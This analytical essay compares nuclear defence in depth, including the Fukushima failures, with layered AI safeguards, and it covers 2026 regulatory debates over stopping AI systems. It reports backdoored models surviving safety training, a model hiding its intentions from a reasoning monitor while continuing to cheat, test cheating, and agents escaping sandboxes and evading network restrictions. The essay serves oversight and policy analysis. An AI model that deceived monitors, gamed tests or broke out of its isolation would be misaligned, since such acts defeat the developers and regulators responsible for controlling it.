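Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. If each of the 12 available generators had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing 11 would have been about 1 in 10²¹.

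The plant's generators were diverse as well as redundant, because the air-cooled ones did not need the seawater pumps. But the switchgear for two of the air-cooled generators was in a basement, so the flood disabled both kinds. Diversity in one part of a system is little use if every version depends on the same vulnerable part downstream.

Decay heat then overheated the fuel. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor by natural circulation, without pumps. Just before the tsunami arrived, the operators had closed the condenser's valves to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, as their procedures required. The condenser did not work when they later tried to reopen the valves, apparently because other valves inside the containment had closed automatically when their control power failed. According to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi*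 (2011) by INPO, an American industry safety body, Unit 1 went 14 hours and 9 minutes without any water injection. The report cites calculations that the core may have begun to be uncovered about three hours after the earthquake.

The pumps at Units 2 and 3 were driven by the reactors' own steam and ran for much longer. Staff at Unit 2 didn't learn that their pump was working until about 11 hours after they lost their instruments. Cooling failed about 36 hours after shutdown at Unit 3 and about 70 hours after at Unit 2. Each reactor then went more than six hours without water, and its core was badly damaged.

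The flood also hampered Level 4. Fire engines could inject water only below about 8 bar, and the pressure in Unit 1 was still near 70 bar on the first evening. Forty workers dragged a 200-metre cable, weighing more than a ton, through the debris to connect a mobile generator at Unit 2. They finished at 15:30 on 12 March. Six minutes later, hydrogen from Unit 1's damaged core exploded and wrecked the cable and generator meant for Unit 2, as well as the hoses for pumping in seawater.

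At Level 5, earthquake damage made it difficult to open the emergency centre 5 km from the plant, and radiation forced staff to leave it within days. Officials had planned to base protective measures on a computer model of radiation doses, but the power failure at the plant cut off the data the model needed, so they based evacuation orders on conditions at the plant instead. The IAEA describes common-cause failures at the first three levels, after which the means for Level 4 were not available.

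This kind of event had been foreseen. In 1996 the IAEA's advisers named flooding among the hazards that could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had made trial calculations that gave flood heights similar to those of 2011, but it was still evaluating them when the wave came and had added no further protection.

### What separation would have changed

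The generator that survived was air-cooled and stood in a separate building on higher ground, and its switchgear also stayed dry. It kept supplying Unit 6, and staff connected it to Unit 5 about 16 hours after the blackout. The plant had power links only between pairs of units, so the generator could not supply Units 1 to 4.

Other plants on the same coast give a better comparison. Okamoto (2012), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, reports that the tsunami was higher than the design level at all four plants it reached. The Onagawa site stood about a metre above the 13-metre wave, but water leaked through trenches and disabled two generators. Tokai Daini lost one seawater pump and the generator that depended on it, but two other generators kept running.

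Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant nearby, lost most of its seawater cooling but kept one outside power line. The operators could therefore monitor their reactors and pump in water by other routes until staff restored normal cooling three days later. Okamoto concludes that electricity can give operators about three days to restore seawater cooling after a plant loses it.

Switchgear that was watertight or installed higher up would therefore probably have given the staff at Fukushima Daiichi working instruments, other working pumps and more time. But it would not have protected the seawater pumps, and the staff would still have had to repair or replace those within the extra time to prevent the accident.

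### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

An AI developer's layers can have a common weakness of the same kind. In October 2025 Dung and Mai asked which of seven alignment techniques would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions:

- cost: a safe system is too expensive or too weak for developers to choose it;
- capability: a model becomes extremely capable, or improves in a sudden jump;
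- deception: a model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned;
- collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead;
- emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely;
- evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- generalisation: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

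Their summary table gives these results:

| Technique | How it works | Vulnerable to |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and the model learns to earn high ratings | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
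| Debate | Two models argue, and a person picks the winner | All except deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | Deception and generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results | Cost and generalisation |

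The first three techniques are inexpensive and fit the usual way of training a model. They also share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses would.

Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose deception, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering covers most of debate's weaknesses. Both remain vulnerable to poor generalisation, and Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system. According to the table's ratings, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no definite weakness, but nobody knows whether developers can combine Scientist AI with current training methods.

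The paper's text differs from its table in places. The text says that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would give that technique four weaknesses instead of two. It also counts capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. These differences weaken the case for the two techniques that the paper considers most promising in theory, but they do not affect the overlap among the three common techniques.

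The analysis is theoretical and, as Dung and Mai acknowledge, exploratory. A weakness in the table means only that a condition brings a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so β cannot be calculated from the table. Most of what the table compares belongs to Level 1. It leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, which Dung and Mai call promising additions because they work so differently.

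One of its recommendations follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a developer already has a layer that fails 1 time in 100. Adding an equally reliable layer that has a β of 0.1 with the first reduces joint failure to about 1 in 900. Adding a fully independent layer that fails 1 time in 20 reduces it to 1 in 2,000, so the less reliable layer is the better choice.

### Measured evidence from language models

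Experiments also show AI safeguards failing together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who gave a model a "backdoor" that made it misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training could fail to remove the backdoor even when used together.

Using a different company's model as a check may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even across providers. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a β. To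 estimate β, researchers would need to know how much more often one model fails when the other has failed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A monitor from the same family as the agent it watches may therefore overlook some of the agent's errors. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a version of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts it had produced.

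A monitor can still be useful when it is related to the model it watches. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that GPT-4o, reading the written reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, was effective at catching it cheating on programming tasks. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model too heavily for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, so training at Level 1 weakened monitoring at Level 2.

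Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down something informative, so a change in the model can weaken the monitor even if the monitor's software stays the same.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose alignment training fails 1 time in 100, and the monitor usually misses 1 bad action in 100. In a tenth of the cases where training fails, however, the model also hides its plans, and the monitor then misses half of its bad actions. The joint failure rate is:

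0.01 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.00059

That is about 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 10,000. Testing the monitor on models that never hide their plans would not reveal the difference.

Filters can have similar problems, and testers have defeated stacks of them by attacking the layers in turn.

A more capable agent could weaken several layers at once, since it may be better at recognising tests, finding gaps in its isolation and hiding its plans from monitors.

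People can also create a common cause by deciding to remove several layers together, as OpenAI did for its July tests.

### How much independence is enough?

Reactor levels are not fully independent either, because they share a site, an operating organisation and often a control room. The IAEA's advisers accept that independent levels are not feasible for some events, such as the sudden rupture of a reactor vessel. After Fukushima, the IAEA concluded that defence in depth remained valid but needed more independence, redundancy, diversity and protection against hazards at every level.

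Partial independence still improves safety. With β = 0.1, two layers that each fail 1 time in 100 are about nine times safer than one. Claiming that they are 100 times safer would be wrong, because that figure assumes the layers fail independently.

AI developers can also choose layers that do not share a model's flaws. A network rule does not come from the model's training data, and no prompt can make an agent leak a password it has never received. A person investigating an alert can notice something that every model missed. Isolation, access control and human response are therefore more likely than a second model used as a filter to fail independently of alignment training.

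The layers can depend on one another in less obvious ways. Human responders who learn about incidents only from AI monitors may not respond when those monitors fail, much as Fukushima's operators could not tell whether Unit 2 still had cooling. An agent that gains administrator access may be able to both loosen its network restrictions and alter the monitoring. Separate accounts, separate computers and an alert that does not rely on a language model would make the layers less dependent on one another.

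### Measuring an AI beta factor

For reactors, analysts estimate β from records of similar equipment at many plants, and they often assume a rough value of 0.1 when they lack better data. An AI developer could measure β more directly by repeating an attack thousands of times. Every layer would have to assess every attempt, including those that an earlier layer would have blocked, because otherwise the developer couldn't learn whether the later layer would have caught them.

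Suppose a developer tests two filters on the same 10,000 harmful attempts, and each filter misses 100. If the filters were independent, about one attempt would get past both. If 11 attempts get past both, the joint failure rate is 0.0011, and the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.1. With so few joint failures, any β from about 0.05 to 0.2 would fit the result. When the layers have different failure rates, the developer can instead compare the second layer's overall failure rate with its failure rate on attempts the first layer missed.

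A pair of layers has no single β, because how often they fail together depends on the threat. Ordinary mistakes, skilled human attackers and a model trying to evade its own safeguards need separate tests. To test the case of an evasive model, researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and check whether the monitors and isolation still work against it. The developer would have to repeat the tests for each new model and each major change to the safeguards.

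Even a careful test measures only the shared causes of failure it includes. Routine trials of Fukushima's diesel generators could show whether the engines would start, but not what would happen to the switchgear in a flood. AI developers therefore also need a list of what their layers have in common, such as a base model, a training dataset, a cloud account or an on-call team. They can then disable or compromise each one in a controlled test and count the layers that still work.

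## May a system run when a layer is missing, and who decides?

When a test or a fault shows that one layer no longer works, somebody has to decide whether the system may keep running on the others. Nuclear operators follow written limits, and a regulator can close a plant that ignores them. In 2026, frontier AI companies mostly made this decision themselves.

### The nuclear rule

In their 1996 report, the IAEA's advisers wrote that having several elements of defence "does not justify continued operation in the absence of one element". They expect all the elements to be available when a plant is at power, and an appropriate number at other times.

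In the earlier example of a pipe that breaks once in 100 years, losing Level 3 would raise the frequency of core damage from once in 100,000 years to about once in 100 years. Only Level 4 would then be left to prevent a large release.

The ban on using accident management to excuse weaknesses at earlier levels has a similar effect. If a plant's emergency pumps turn out to be too small, the owner cannot leave them as they are and rely on fire engines instead. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not justify a known gap in the isolation of its agents by promising to shut them down quickly.

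### Operating limits and repair times

Pumps and generators need repairs, so a plant that had to shut down whenever any part was out of service would hardly ever run. Operators therefore follow technical specifications, which are limits and conditions derived mainly from the plant's design. In the United States these are part of the operating licence. For each important system, they set how much of it must work, how often staff must test it, and what staff must do, and by when, if less of it works than required.

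Emergency diesel generators are a typical case. A US reactor commonly has two. If one fails, staff usually have 72 hours to repair it, although the NRC has allowed some plants up to 14 days. If they miss the deadline, they must shut the reactor down within 6 hours and cool it within 36. If both generators fail, staff have about two hours to restore one.

The deadline limits how much extra risk the plant takes. Suppose that core damage normally has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, and that losing one generator makes it ten times more likely. Three days in that condition add a probability of:

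(10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) × 3/365 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷

A whole year would add about 120 times as much. An immediate shutdown has risks too, because it disturbs the plant and the fuel still needs cooling afterwards.

Reactor operators sometimes have to relax a limit to run a test. US specifications include exceptions for certain physics tests, which list in advance the limits staff may suspend and those they must keep. A similar exception for OpenAI's July tests might have let the company switch off its classifiers only while the isolation was sound. Agents had broken through the isolation days before OpenAI resumed the tests.

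Limits also depend on staff knowing the state of the plant. At Three Mile Island, having the feedwater valves closed broke the plant's limits, but the operators had not noticed that they were closed.

### A regulator that can say no

Each country is fully responsible for the safety of its own nuclear plants. National regulators grant operating licences and can suspend them. The IAEA can only advise, so it cannot close a reactor.

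In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The equipment worked, but the NRC no longer trusted the people running it. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

Regulators can also give way to owners. In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, so that workers could look for cracks. The owner wanted to wait for the next refuelling, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced its decision.

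Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced it in 2012 with a more independent body, which made operators meet new standards before restarting their reactors. From September 2013 to August 2015, no reactor in Japan ran.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a rule like the nuclear one, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Even under the old pledge, Anthropic itself would have judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

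The longest list of stoppages comes from OpenAI, which acted after the July attack on Hugging Face and again after an agent got past network restrictions in September. Help Net Security describes the August measures, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* covers the September pause.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it did before resuming |
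|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied; much of the Astra work was still paused in mid-August | Checked each workload separately |
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments; expanded monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller training runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
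| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Had agents attack the isolation, then repaired the weaknesses they found |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Not applicable |

Anthropic also announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining (the first round of training) for its next model. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wanted the time for work on security and alignment.

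OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security standards, so these pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes give up progress for safety. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and OpenAI's main pauses came only after agents had escaped. A nuclear limit requires action as soon as a protection is missing, even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing a serious alert is also a fixed deadline, but it applies only after a monitor has detected suspicious behaviour.

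The restart in October also lacked an outside check. During OpenAI's own tests, agents had escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. After the repairs, OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. When the NRC orders a plant to close, its own inspectors check the repairs before the plant restarts.

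In December 2026, OpenAI is again training its most capable models, with internet access barred. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* reports that OpenAI released a new model on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

### Who outside the company can order a stop?

The European Union has the strongest existing powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a recall would have had little effect on the unreleased research model that took part in the July attack.

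The US government relies on cooperation. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that AI executives at the White House on 29 September committed their companies to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules. Companies that break this voluntary accord face no legal penalty.

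The government's own testers may also lack independence. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, so this raises the same concern as Japan's old regulator did, that the people checking safety answer to people with other aims.

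Some states are developing outside checks on AI. Illinois has an AI audit law. California recently passed one law on independent organisations that assess AI systems and another that creates a public register of AI auditors. Auditors can discover that a layer is missing, but someone else needs the power to act on their findings.

California officials cannot yet order the immediate shutdown of an AI model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a November state report that recommended giving them this power and letting developers then challenge the order in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state would also set baseline standards for every stage from training to use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading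 AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would first have to approve these proposals.

California is suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. This is close to an accusation of running a system with a layer missing, but a court will consider it months after the event.

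The proposals before American lawmakers differ most in who could stop a model and what they would have to show first:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | State officials, with court review afterwards | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| American AI Security Act | The federal government, after a review by the National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations |
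| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | A new federal department | Regulators have not yet set safety requirements |

A nuclear operator has to show that its plant meets the conditions of its licence. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would instead have to show that a model was about to cause very serious harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. A missing safeguard would not be enough by itself. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no disclosed incident has caused harm that serious. Amodei's November proposals go further, with risk assessments before training and government authority to block models that fail safety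 tests.

The American AI Security Act is closer to licensing, but a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. A reactor owner whose application is late in the queue has to wait. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders would suspend all advanced AI development until regulators had set requirements, and would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions.

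Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, also wants to put the burden on developers. She would bar them from releasing a model until they prove that its safeguards stop people from using it to plan attacks. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she describes a study in which undercover government investigators got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots within about 12 hours.

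Any strong federal law will probably need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, enough to override a presidential veto. In January, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks narrower measures such as mandatory incident reporting have a better chance.

### Hazard levels modelled on nuclear categories

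*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November that names no author or issuing body, takes its main idea directly from nuclear practice. Federal agencies, including the Department of Energy's national laboratories, would have six months to define and publish a common scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models.

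These hazard levels would be capability tiers rather than levels of defence. The Energy Department sorts most of its nuclear facilities by how much radioactive material they hold and how far away an accident could cause harm. An AI scale would have to rely on tests of what a model can do, and cheating made those tests unreliable for GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposal would still take the choice of tier away from the developer, who has a commercial interest in a low one. Companies that hid serious risks could face penalties, but the framework does not explicitly give the examiners power to stop a model.

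### Should AI developers copy nuclear practice?

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, wants AI companies to work more like the aviation and nuclear industries. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he blamed the recent incidents on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", The Straits Times reports. He argues that people will always make mistakes, so companies need careful planning and redundant safeguards to keep one mistake from causing a disaster. His argument is about how organisations work, so it applies even though AI lacks a reactor's known physics.

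The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj favours peer review within the industry, like that of INPO, which US nuclear operators founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it, and a poor grade can raise the owner's insurance costs. Peer reviewers know the work well, but they cannot close a plant. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom's management before 1987 with little effect, and only the NRC's order forced a change.

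Peer review also suited the nuclear industry of that time. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and most utilities did not compete with one another because each served its own region. AI companies also suffer when a competitor has a serious incident, but they compete for the same customers, and a visiting reviewer could learn valuable secrets.

Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would keep the general principles of nuclear safety and take the detailed controls from cybersecurity. A list of controls would not settle who may order a system to stop when one of them fails.

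Critics object that nuclear-style approval is too slow. The NRC took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released another model about 11 weeks later. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language account of an article in that magazine, contrasts nuclear weapons, which states built and still control, with AI, which private companies are developing faster than states can regulate it.

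US nuclear operators can make many changes to their plants without asking the NRC first, as long as a change adds no more than minimal risk. An AI regulator could similarly license a developer's safeguards and review only major changes, rather than approve every model from scratch. It would need a reliable way to tell minor updates from dangerous ones, which current tests do not always provide.

Cost is another objection. Developers pay for the safeguards themselves, such as the extra 20% of computing that OpenAI's monitoring needs, and for complying with different rules in different places. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a patchwork of state rules as costly and confusing and calls for one federal law to replace them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding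 federal standards that states could still exceed, because they fear Congress will replace strong state laws with a weaker federal law.

Competition makes it harder for an AI developer to stop when a layer is missing. A utility that closes a reactor for repairs loses money, but it can reopen to the same customers. An AI developer that stops alone may fall behind permanently, which helps explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge. A rule that bound every American developer would remove that disadvantage within the United States, but it would not bind developers in other countries. One of Amodei's reasons for opposing a full pause is the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.
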